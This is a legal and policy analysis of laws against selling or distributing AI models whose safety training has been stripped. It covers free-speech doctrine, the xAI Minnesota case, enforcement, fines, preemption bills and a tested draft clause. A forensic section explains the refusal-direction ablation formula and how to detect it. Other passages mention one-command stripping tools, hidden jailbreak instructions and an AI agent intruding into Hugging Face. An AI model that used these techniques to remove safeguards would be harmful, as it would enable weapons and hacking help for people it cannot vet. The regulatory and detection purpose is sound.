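xAI argues that the law is an overbroad, content-based ban on speech. The law borrows a definition of "intimate part" that includes the breast and inner thigh, so it might cover a realistic picture of a man without a shirt. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports that the company's examples include an image of two politicians, J.D. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objects that the law ignores consent and intent. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that its lawyer,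 Robert Dunn, suggested a law focused on consent and distribution, with protection for platforms that act in good faith. The Justice Department took no position on an injunction but filed a statement criticising the law. It pointed out that federal law requires knowledge and lack of consent and exempts matters of public concern.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argues that any speech belongs to Grok's users, and that xAI can't sue on their behalf because it forbids the images at issue and has sued users who make them. This argument would be much weaker against Abliteration, which wants its customers to get answers that other companies refuse to give.

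The state then argues, citing *Corley*, *Green* and *Defense Distributed*, that HF 1606 regulates a feature of a tool and therefore deserves intermediate scrutiny at most. This is plausible for a program that only undresses people in pictures, but less so for a general image generator like Grok, because the law applies to Grok only when a picture shows particular content. On overbreadth, the state says that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead, and that an artist can use Photoshop under the law's exemption for human skill. It adds that the ban excludes parody because it covers only images realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. But that limit doesn't exclude all parody, since a caption can make a realistic picture an obvious joke.

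Minnesota has a better answer than supporters of a law on safety removal to the suggestion that existing laws are enough. Those laws mostly deal with sharing images, and FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* quotes Molly Kelley, whose likeness a family friend had used, saying that the harm happens when someone creates the image. The state could also cite its legislative record, in which three women testified about one man who had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others, and an advocacy group reported that nudification apps had 24 million users in a single month. Supporters of a law on safety removal do not yet have a comparable record.

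The trial judge has so far ruled on none of this. His orders, and the appeals court's, decided the following:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason given | Ruling on free speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31 | Trial court refused a temporary restraining order | xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing | None |
| September 4 | Trial court refused a preliminary injunction | Delay, no proof of irreparable harm, and the public interest | None |
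| Early September | Trial court refused an injunction during the appeal | The same delay and lack of proven harm | None |
| October 2 | Eighth Circuit granted an injunction during the appeal | None | None stated |

Judge Frank's July order in *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026) said that the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He set a faster timetable and heard both sides on August 19. In September he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He called the constitutional issues complex and left them for the state's motion to dismiss. AI Challenge Watch's litigation tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, confirms that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. By then xAI had changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota,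 which eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* describes as a further problem for xAI's request.

xAI appealed the same day. Frank then refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. The Eighth Circuit did so on October 2, in an order of one sentence (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) relays CBS Minnesota's account). MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold, although xAI's original motion had asked only for protection for itself.

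Judges normally consider the likely outcome before they grant such an injunction, so the order suggests that at least some of them think xAI has a serious case. The result is surprising because in February the same court refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law for a state legislator who had waited 16 months, as Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports. But an unexplained order does not establish whether the law is constitutional or what level of scrutiny applies. The appeal was still pending on November 4, when the law professor Jeff Kosseff wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) that it might settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

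In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require him to know its contents. Without that requirement, booksellers would sell only what they had read. A strict-liability rule for AI could similarly make companies block lawful images or answers to be safe. The intent and effect clauses modelled on section 1201 and the Clean Air Act would avoid this problem, because each requires the supplier to know about the removal or act for the purpose of removal.

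### Speech that helps people commit crimes

Some speech gets little or no protection, but few of Abliteration's answers fit the exceptions. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a government may punish incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A model that writes password-stealing code on request isn't urging anyone to act. But Kosseff told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that there is no debate about whether governments may regulate intimate images of children.

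Speech that forms part of a crime is also unprotected. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage* (1949), the Supreme Court upheld an order against peaceful picketing because the picketers were trying to force a company into an illegal agreement. The First Amendment would not protect a removal service that helped a known customer plan a theft. This exception is less likely to apply if the service only sold him general access, because that sale is much less directly connected to the crime.

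Instruction manuals are the closest comparison. Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a book of advice for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry, hired by a Maryland woman's former husband, followed many of its instructions when he murdered the woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. The victims' families sued the publisher. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, since the book gave detailed help with murder and a jury could find that Paladin intended to assist murderers. Paladin had conceded this intent, but only for the purposes of its summary judgment motion. It settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

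Rice v. Paladin Enterprises supports liability for detailed technical help even when that help is only words. But Paladin conceded that it intended to help criminals, which Abliteration would not do, and Abliteration sells a general tool that produces a different answer for each customer. Congress took a similar approach in 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to help with a violent federal crime or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for one. An AI statute with those conditions would be very likely to survive a free-speech challenge, but it would cover almost no removal services.

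### Advertising

Under *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), advertising gets no protection if it is misleading or concerns illegal activity. Otherwise, the government must show that a restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. If the law bans the sale of altered models, it can also ban advertisements for them.

A marketing test that leaves the product lawful is much riskier. Congress once let pharmacists mix certain drugs without the usual federal approval as long as they didn't advertise them. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the advertising condition by five votes to four, because the government could have limited the drugs' sale in other ways. A law that let Abliteration sell an altered GLM-5.3 but punished it for advertising the alteration would have the same defect.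 A statute can still allow advertisements as evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), the Court confirmed that prosecutors may use a defendant's words to prove motive or intent, so a page promising a model without guardrails could help prove that the seller meant to remove them.

### Vagueness, overbreadth and *Moody*

A law is too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials decide case by case. Courts are stricter when a law restricts speech. A ban on weakening "safety features" would invite a vagueness challenge. A list of hazards, a published test method and a register of covered models would answer most of that challenge. A knowledge requirement would also help, because it protects people who break the law by accident. The trial judge in *Defense Distributed* found New Jersey's statute clear enough because it described both the files and what people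 must not be able to make with them.

An overbreadth challenge asks a court to strike down a whole law because too many of its applications are unconstitutional, even if the law could validly apply to the challenger. *Moody* made such facial challenges harder. NetChoice, a trade group, challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had concentrated on the main feeds of sites such as Facebook, and nobody had examined how the laws would affect direct messages, online marketplaces or payment services. A court must now work out everything a law covers, decide which applications are unconstitutional, and compare them with the legitimate ones.

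A removal service would therefore need evidence about the whole industry. It could cite the ambiguous applications in the 10a Labs study, but would still have to show that the Constitution protects them. A narrow anti-trafficking rule would probably survive a facial challenge. *Moody* gives the rule much less protection against a challenge from one sympathetic person, such as a biology teacher who can't buy access to a model that will answer her questions. Good exemptions matter most against that kind of challenge.

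### Who decides what models refuse

Some critics would object to the law even if every court upheld it. They would say that a government that can forbid people to remove a model's refusals can decide what the model refuses to discuss. TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns that governments could use control over AI to rewrite history and slant accounts of the present. China already requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's R1 refuses some political questions as a result. The American government has political views about AI too, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A later Congress could add election misinformation, abortion or criticism of the police to the law's list of hazards.

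Supporters can partly answer these objections by pointing out that a removal ban would neither require developers to train refusals nor stop people from altering models for personal use. Courts would also be far more hostile to extending the ban to refusals on a political topic than to covering refusals about nerve agents, because suppressing one side of a public debate is among the clearest violations of the First Amendment.

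Critics can reply that most people use whatever model is convenient, so a ban on suppliers would influence what the public reads even if experts could get around it. They are right that lawsuits take years and that companies often comply in the meantime. Congress can reduce this danger by listing the hazards in the statute, denying agencies the power to add to the list, and making it expire unless a later Congress renews it. The statute should also state that refusals on political, religious or historical subjects are never covered safeguards.

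A mandatory baseline would make a removal ban more coherent but also much more vulnerable to the free-speech objection. Congress would be telling developers what their models must decline to say, which resembles compelled speech. The Supreme Court has been wary of laws that prescribe a private speaker's message. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against California's requirement that pregnancy centres post notices about state services.

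### The tests ranked by constitutional risk

The order below runs from the safest test to the riskiest and assumes an otherwise well-drafted statute with research exemptions.

| Test | Likely standard | Main weakness in court | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use test that punishes only the user | Ordinary criminal law | Almost none | Very low |
| Intent to enable crime | Speech integral to crime, or *Rice* | Few; proof is the difficulty | Low |
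| Intent to remove a safeguard | Intermediate, if judges follow *Green* | The hazard list sorts answers by subject | Moderate |
| Effect test with actual knowledge | Intermediate, on the same condition | The same list, and no bad purpose | Moderate |
| Use test that makes the supplier liable for answers | Strict, if liability depends on what the model said | Suppliers may block lawful answers | Moderate to high |
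| Marketing test for a product that stays lawful | *Central Hudson* | *Western States* | High |
| Capability ban | Probably strict | It bans a source of information for what it can tell people | Very high |

The intent test for removing a safeguard is slightly more likely than the effect test to survive a free-speech challenge, because courts upheld a statute with nearly the same structure in *Corley* and *Green*. No appeals court has ruled on a free-speech claim of this kind against the Clean Air Act's wording, which the effect test follows. The difference in risk is small if the effect test requires actual knowledge, larger under a "should know" standard, and larger still under strict liability.

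Supplier liability is more vulnerable to a free-speech objection than a duty to check customers or keep records, because a jury would have to decide that a particular answer was harmful. Negligence and product liability claims generally raise First Amendment issues when they target AI outputs, according to the Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI*. A duty to check customers or keep records depends less on the content of any answer, though *Lamont* would help a customer who objected to identifying herself.

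A capability ban might still survive a free-speech challenge if it applied to a model that demonstrably helps people make biological weapons, because the government's interest is so strong and the restricted information so narrow. A similar ban on everything an altered GLM-5.3 can explain would almost certainly be struck down.

### Article 10 of the European Convention

European courts would instead apply Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU member state and protects the right to receive and impart information. Restrictions must be clearly set out in law, pursue a listed aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and be "necessary in a democratic society". Judges weigh the harm a law addresses against its burden on expression and give national authorities some latitude, so less depends on whether the law targets content. In *Neij and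 Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), two founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay argued that their convictions for assisting copyright infringement violated Article 10. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 10 covered running the site, but rejected their complaint because Sweden had good reasons to protect copyright and the founders had done nothing to remove the infringing files. A ban on services that strip safety training would probably pass the same test if it had clear definitions, research exemptions and moderate penalties. A long prison sentence for posting altered weights that nobody had misused would be harder to justify.

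## Who can enforce a ban, and against whom

Abliteration has a website, a California address and paying customers, so a regulator would know where to send a court order. Most other suppliers are accounts on model-sharing sites, often with no real name. An enforcement plan has to cover both kinds of supplier, and the companies whose servers, websites and payment systems they use.

### How the supply is organised

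*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the 10a Labs study, has the most detailed count of altered models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 known producers had posted. It collected 17,727 repositories (pages that each hold a set of files), dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 classified 3,471 of these as original altered models and 8,164 as redistributions, which are copies that someone has repackaged, usually by compressing them to run on a home computer. Nobody checked the classifications by hand, and the search left out other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

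One study found at least 1,055 producers of altered models. Of these, 61% had posted only one, while 22 producers accounted for 31% of the originals. The study cites earlier work by Sokhansanj (2025), which examined 8,608 altered models and found that the top 5% of producers accounted for 60% of them. The two studies used different samples, but both found a small group of very active producers.

Repackaging is even more concentrated. Three accounts made 52% of the redistributions in the study: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). Hugging Face could remove all of these by closing the three accounts. It would also be fairly easy to prove what some of the account holders knew, since Triangle104 chose models by looking for words such as "uncensored" in their descriptions.

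Redistribution undoes much of this advantage. Other accounts have made about 1,800 repackaged copies of huihui-ai's 192 original models, and those copies would remain even if Hugging Face deleted every original. Triangle104's account has disappeared from Hugging Face since the researchers collected their data, but copies of its models persist elsewhere. Producers can also replace what a site deletes. Before Heretic appeared in November 2025, they posted about 89 original altered models a month, and afterwards they posted about 338 a month.

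Closing whole accounts would also remove a lot of lawful material. The account RichardErkhov has posted more than 26,000 models, and closing it would delete about 70 other models for each altered one. A removal order should therefore name particular files.

### Points of control

In July 2026 a counter-terrorism specialist proposed that cloud companies, model-sharing sites and firms that run models for customers share legal responsibility with the original developer. Firms that run models would also make proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. This is a sensible starting point, but these companies know very different amounts about what they handle, so a statute should set each one's duty separately.

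A hosted service is the best target for a ban. A court can order it to stop, and it can't easily hide because customers have to find it. Security testers and others who can't run a large model themselves would lose access. But the operator may reopen abroad or under a new name, and its models may already be circulating. Venice.ai commissioned an altered Mistral model from the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. Other people then posted 73 repackaged copies on Hugging Face, and an order against Venice.ai would not affect those copies.

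The law could require model-sharing sites to remove a file once they receive a notice that identifies it, much as Britain's new offences do. A duty to search for altered models would be much riskier for lawful users. About 30% of the repositories that matched the 10a Labs keywords were unrelated to safety removal, so a site that deleted every match would have removed more than 5,000 unrelated repositories. Uploaders would respond by choosing bland names or moving to another site.

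The duty should also cover Ollama, a program with its own library of models that users can download with one command. Of the 1,643 applications in the study, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions, and only 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. Thirty percent of the applications use the Dolphin family of models, largely because Ollama offers it by default. But a ban on removing safety training might not cover several Dolphin models, because their maker trained them from base models, using data with the refusals filtered out.

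Code hosts such as GitHub matter mainly because they host Heretic and similar tools. If the statute covers tools, a court could order GitHub to take them down, but research code might be removed too. In October 2020 the American record industry's trade association invoked section 1201 to make GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos. Users quickly posted copies, and GitHub restored the program the next month after concluding that it did not break any digital lock. A new statute should give a tool's author a quick way to contest a removal in court.

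Cloud computing firms rent out the machines that a large model needs. A court could order such a firm to cut off a named removal service without affecting other customers. Requiring the firm to find these services itself would be much more intrusive, because it would have to inspect what hospitals, banks and laboratories were running. Requiring identity checks would fall between the two. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud firms verify their foreign customers, but it had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. A removal service could move to a foreign cloud, though it might pay more, and anyone using a small model could run it at home.

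Payment processors can cut off a seller's income wherever the seller lives. A 2006 law on internet gambling requires American payment companies to have procedures to block illegal bets, and Congress could write a similar rule for removal services. But processors might drop lawful businesses to be safe. In July 2025 the online game shop Steam removed some adult games to satisfy payment companies' rules, and a firm that sells lawful security models might similarly lose its account. Sellers could switch to cryptocurrency, though that would put off some customers, and the rule would not affect free downloads.

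App stores have less influence because Abliteration sells through a website and an API. A statute could fine a store that knowingly keeps offering an app built around an altered model. The 2024 law on TikTok set a penalty of up to $5,000 per American user. Apple and Google might respond by rejecting general-purpose apps that let users choose their own model. Developers could avoid the stores by using Telegram, a messaging service where 110 of the applications in the study can run as chatbots.

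Only the original developer can act before the weights are public. Under the supply-chain proposal, developers would try to strip the safety training from their own models before release and publish the results. If the safeguards came off easily and the model was very capable, the developer might limit or cancel the release. Publishing the results would be useful and take little effort. But safety training is so easy to strip that a rule requiring models to resist it would block the release of most capable American models. That would hurt lawful users, and foreign developers could ignore the rule.

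The most workable plan puts the main prohibition on whoever supplies the altered model. Model-sharing sites would remove files after receiving notice, and cloud and payment companies would act only on a court order that names the customer.

### Anonymous and foreign sellers

An investigator can often identify an anonymous seller through the companies the seller uses. A sharing site has the uploader's email address and login records, and a payment processor usually has a bank account. The statute should let the agency sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena these companies, as Microsoft did with Storm-2139. The agency may never find an uploader who uses a throwaway email address and takes no money, in which case it would have to settle for removing the file.

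An American court can fine a foreign seller, but collecting the fine usually takes the help of another government, which the FCC did not get from China in its largest jammer case. Orders against American intermediaries are more useful. For example, the company that manages .com addresses is in Virginia, so a court can order it to disable a .com address wherever the owner lives. The operator can move to an address that another country controls, but by then it may also have lost its American cloud account and card payments, and replacing all three takes time.

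### Proving that a model was altered

An investigator can begin as an ordinary customer of a hosted service. She sends it new questions about the listed hazards and puts the same questions to an original GLM-5.3 that she runs herself with the same settings. If the original refuses 90% of them and the service refuses 3%, she has shown that the safety training does not work on this service, but not yet that someone altered the weights. The service might be running the original model and adding a hidden jailbreak instruction to every query. A ban on safety removal would not cover jailbreaks unless the drafter added them.

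To find out whether a model's safety training has been removed, an investigator needs the weights and the software that runs them. If the weights are downloadable, she can simply compare the altered file with the original. If the model is hosted, she needs a court order, and she should get it before the operator learns of the investigation, because the operator can delete the files in seconds.

Refusal ablation can leave a recognisable trace. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. In the standard method, someone finds a direction r (a list of numbers scaled to length one) that is associated with refusals and removes it from each matrix W that could produce it:

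W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

Subtracting the altered matrix from the original therefore gives

W − W′ = r(rᵀW)

Every column of the result is a multiple of r. If the investigator finds the same direction in many matrices, she has strong evidence of ablation, because ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to produce that pattern. She could then put r back into the altered model and check whether the refusals return.

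Removing a model's refusal direction from its weights doesn't always leave a clear trace. Some tools remove a different direction from each layer, and compression adds rounding errors that partly hide the pattern. Fine-tuning that removes safety training leaves no comparable trace, so an investigator would need the training data. If a service suppresses refusals only while the model is running, the weights will match the original exactly and the evidence will be in the software.

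Proving who altered the model is a separate task. The investigator can compute the file's hash, a short code that is practically unique to each file, and compare it with the hashes of altered models on public sites. If the service's file matches one that huihui-ai posted, the service probably downloaded it. Having downloaded the file would be no defence under part (b) of either draft clause. But if the service is accused of altering models to order, the investigator has to prove who did the work, and would look for invoices, messages to the customer and bills for the computers used.

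A reseller such as AllModels may not have any weights to hand over. The agency would have to get them from the companies that host the models, and then use the reseller's product names and advertising to show that the reseller knew what it was selling.

### How large a fine must be

Suppose a hosted service has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month. Its revenue is

2,000 × $20 × 12 = $480,000 a year

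This example assumes that half of this is profit, that the service sells two altered models for one year, and that its owner cares only about money. A fine deters the owner if the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the $240,000 profit. The table uses amounts from three existing laws: the FCC's maximum of $122,500 per jammer model, California's $5,000 per violation of its AI labelling law, with each day counted as a separate violation, and the Clean Air Act's $5,911 per defeat device, applied here to each customer.

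| Basis of the fine | Maximum | Expected fine at 50% odds | At 10% odds | At 2% odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per model (2 × $122,500) | $245,000 | $122,500 | $24,500 | $4,900 |
| Per violation, counted daily (365 × $5,000) | $1,825,000 | $912,500 | $182,500 | $36,500 |
| Per customer (2,000 × $5,911) | $11,822,000 | $5,911,000 | $1,182,200 | $236,440 |

The fine per model fails even at 50% odds, because a seller can serve any number of customers with one model. The daily fine works at 50% but not at 10%. The fine per customer works at 10% and narrowly fails at 2%. It also rises with the number of customers, so it is the best of the three for a hosted service.

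But these are maximum fines, and defeat-device sellers have usually paid a small fraction of theirs. A small company may also be unable to pay. If this one had $300,000 in the bank, it could lose no more than that, so raising the maximum would make no difference. A 10% chance of losing it all would be an expected loss of only $30,000. The statute should therefore make the people who run the service personally liable and let a court order the service to close.

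The chance of a fine depends on the type of seller. An agency could find Abliteration in an afternoon, so for a company like that the chance depends mostly on whether officials choose to act. A 2% chance is more realistic for an anonymous seller abroad. No plausible fine would deter that seller, and the agency's time is better spent cutting off the seller's payments and servers.

### Federal or state enforcement

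A state can act before Congress does. California could act against Abliteration because the company is located there, and another state could prohibit sales to its own residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The greater threat to a state law on safety removal is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

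In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a state ban on removing safety training would stay in force unless a court struck it down, but the state might lose broadband money or face a federal lawsuit. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order. Congress had already refused to go as far as the administration wanted when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

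In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a narrower preemption bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still regulate what happens once a model is available, including its "distribution, offering, or use".

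The draft treats anyone who fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the new version, and everything they do before making it available counts as development. A state therefore could not forbid Abliteration to alter GLM-5.3, but it could forbid the company to sell access to the result. More generally, a state could not ban private alteration, but it could still enforce most of an anti-trafficking rule. It is less clear how the draft would apply to tools. Heretic isn't an AI model, but people use it to modify one, so its author could argue that a state ban on supplying it regulates development.

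The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Reps. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks, outside audits of that work, and reporting of serious incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. Unlike the June draft, the bill sets no expiry date for this preemption of state law. According to Trahan's office, the sponsors rewrote the proposal after criticism from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports it.

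| State rule | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on altering a model | Displaced | Probably survives |
| Ban on selling access to altered models or distributing their weights | Survives | Probably survives |
| Ban on supplying removal tools | Uncertain | Probably survives |
| Duty to train refusals into a model before release | Displaced | Uncertain |
| Duty on a removal service to check customers and keep records | Survives | Probably survives |
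| Duty on a removal service to report catastrophic misuse | Survives | Displaced if the service counts as a developer |

Abliteration would probably count as a developer under the July bill, which covers any entity that "produces" a model for others to use. A state that wants incident reports should put that duty in a separate section, so that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes that duty down.

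The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the release of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would normally extend to any version made by modifying the model's weights. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them. If the Secretary suspended GLM-5.3, the order would cover Abliteration's altered copy, but Abliteration could argue that it isn't bound because it works independently of Z.ai. Congress could close this gap by also binding anyone who supplies a modified version after receiving notice of the order.

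In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of Senate talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block an unsafe release, and override state AI laws. The senators had published no text, so it was unclear which state laws they meant. A broad override could be the worst result for supporters of a ban on removing safety training, because it might cancel a state's ban while the federal duties applied only to companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI.

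The Senate talks had stalled by September 29. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that without a bipartisan agreement, any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Two House committees received H.R. 9925 on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In early December, there was no public sign that either chamber was close to passing a bill. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

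A ban should not rely on a single enforcer, whichever legislature passes it. The Justice Department abandoned its criminal cases over defeat devices within weeks of a change in policy, and it could do the same with cases against removal services. The July bill lets state attorneys general who opt in sue for violations of its reporting and audit rules. A federal ban on safety removal could give every state attorney general the same power, so that California could still sue Abliteration if the federal government chose not to.

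## A draft clause tested on ten cases

A few words in a statute can determine whether Abliteration, a graduate student or a cloud company breaks the law. The clause below is the author's illustration and doesn't come from any bill. Its first paragraph ends in a blank that a drafter could fill with any of the five tests.

> 1. Prohibition. No person may offer to the public or provide a product, a service, a model or access to a model … [one of five endings].
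> 2. Covered safeguard. This means training that makes an open-weight model refuse, in ordinary use, to help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, or child sexual abuse material. Refusals on political, religious or historical subjects never count.
> 3. Covered models. These are open-weight models that the agency has tested and listed because they give substantial help with one of those hazards, and altered versions of those models.
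> 4. Knowledge. A person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact is treated as knowing it.
> 5. Exemptions. The prohibition does not apply to (a) research papers and the code that readers need to check them; (b) supply to a named recipient for research, for government testing, or for security testing that the owner of the target system has authorised in writing; or (c) sharing within one organisation.
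> 6. Penalty. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each paying customer or, for free supply, up to $10,000 a day. It may also hold the people who run a business personally liable and order them to stop.

The maximum per customer is about 42 times what someone on the $10-a-month plan in Abliteration's *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API* pays in a year.

| Version | Ending of the prohibition |
|---|---|
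| Intent | … designed or altered primarily to remove a covered safeguard, if the person knows of that purpose. |
| Marketing | … while promoting it as free of a covered safeguard or able to remove one. |
| Effect | … knowing that a principal effect of it, or of an earlier alteration to it, is to remove a covered safeguard. |
| Capability | … that is capable of removing a covered safeguard or of giving substantial help with a listed hazard. |
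| Use | … that a customer uses to commit a crime involving a listed hazard, if the person knew the customer planned to. |

### The cases

1. Service for red teams: a company sells anyone access to an altered GLM-5.3, calls it unrestricted and forbids crime in its terms.
2. Service for criminals: the same company advertises on fraud forums that its model writes ransomware.
3. Free tool: an anonymous developer posts a program that strips almost any model with one command. The page has installation instructions and no other description.
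4. Paper with code: a researcher publishes a study of how refusals work, with code that removes them.
5. Safety institute: its staff strip their own copy of a model for testing and share it with nobody outside.
6. Cloud firm: a customer strips a model on rented machines without the firm's knowledge.
7. Hosting site: other people have uploaded thousands of altered models and labelled them as such. Nobody has sent the site a notice about a particular file.
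8. Censorship remover: a firm retrains a Chinese model to answer political questions, leaves its refusals about weapons and hacking in place, and advertises it as "uncensored".
9. Medical firm: it fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters for hospitals. Staff notice a few answers that the original would have refused, but they don't investigate.
10. Home user: she strips a model on her own computer and gives it to no one.

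Assume, in line with the public record so far, that nobody has traced a crime to any of these suppliers.

### Which cases a law should cover

Almost any legislature that wanted this law would want it to cover the service for criminals. Few would want to punish the researcher, the safety institute, the unwitting cloud firm, the censorship remover or the medical firm. People disagree about the other four cases.

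The best argument for leaving the red-team service alone comes from an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems using tens of thousands of automated actions (Fortune, 2026). The security team asked leading American models for help, but their guardrails could not distinguish incident responders from attackers. According to The Stack, the team then ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 traces of the intrusion. Defenders do sometimes need a model that refuses less, and they need it within hours. But GLM-5.2 was publicly available, and an anti-trafficking rule would also have let the team strip the safety training from its own copy. The incident is therefore a stronger argument for keeping open models available than for letting a company sell stripped ones to strangers.

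Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, defends free tools by arguing that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine." But a ban that did not cover such tools would miss most new altered models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found no altered models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, and by early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new ones.

Hugging Face seems unsure what to do about altered models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counts more than 6,500 of them on the site in July. The site's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, which may or may not cover an altered model. In early October the site removed a GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". It left up another altered GLM-5.3 by the same person, who claims it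 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says the site naturally attracts people with bad intentions.

MacCarthy would go further and ban open models that fail a government safety assessment, with hosting sites and cloud firms enforcing the ban. He accepts that determined criminals might still get the models, but expects a ban to drive the models underground, where ordinary companies would not look for them. Masnick (2026) takes the industry's side in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* and describes a letter Nvidia organised against restricting open-weight models. A signatory could still support a narrow ban on removal services. Nvidia has a stake in how the law treats hosting sites because it is buying Hugging Face.

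A ban would be hard to enforce against the home user because her model doesn't need an internet connection, as Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes. The history of the Clean Air Act suggests that a legislature can leave her out at first. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2009), the ban on disabling a vehicle's emissions controls after sale covered only manufacturers and dealers in 1970. Congress added repair businesses and fleet operators in 1977, and private owners in 1990.

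The count below assumes a legislature that wants to cover both hosted services and the free tool, and nobody else.

### Results for the five versions

The table leaves out the list of covered models and the exemptions, so any difference between the columns comes only from the ending. A miss is a case the clause should catch but doesn't, and a wrongful catch is a case it catches but shouldn't.

| Case | Should the law catch it? | Intent | Marketing | Effect | Capability | Use |
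|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service for red teams | Yes (disputed) | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Service for criminals | Yes | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Free tool | Yes (disputed) | Caught | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Paper with code | No | Unclear | Not caught | Caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Safety institute | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
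| Cloud firm | No | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Caught | Not caught |
| Hosting site | No (disputed) | Unclear | Not caught | Unclear | Caught | Not caught |
| Censorship remover | No | Not caught | Unclear | Not caught | Unclear | Not caught |
| Medical firm | No | Not caught | Not caught | Unclear | Unclear | Not caught |
| Home user | No (disputed) | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught |
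| **Misses** | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Wrongful catches** | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **Unclear** | | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

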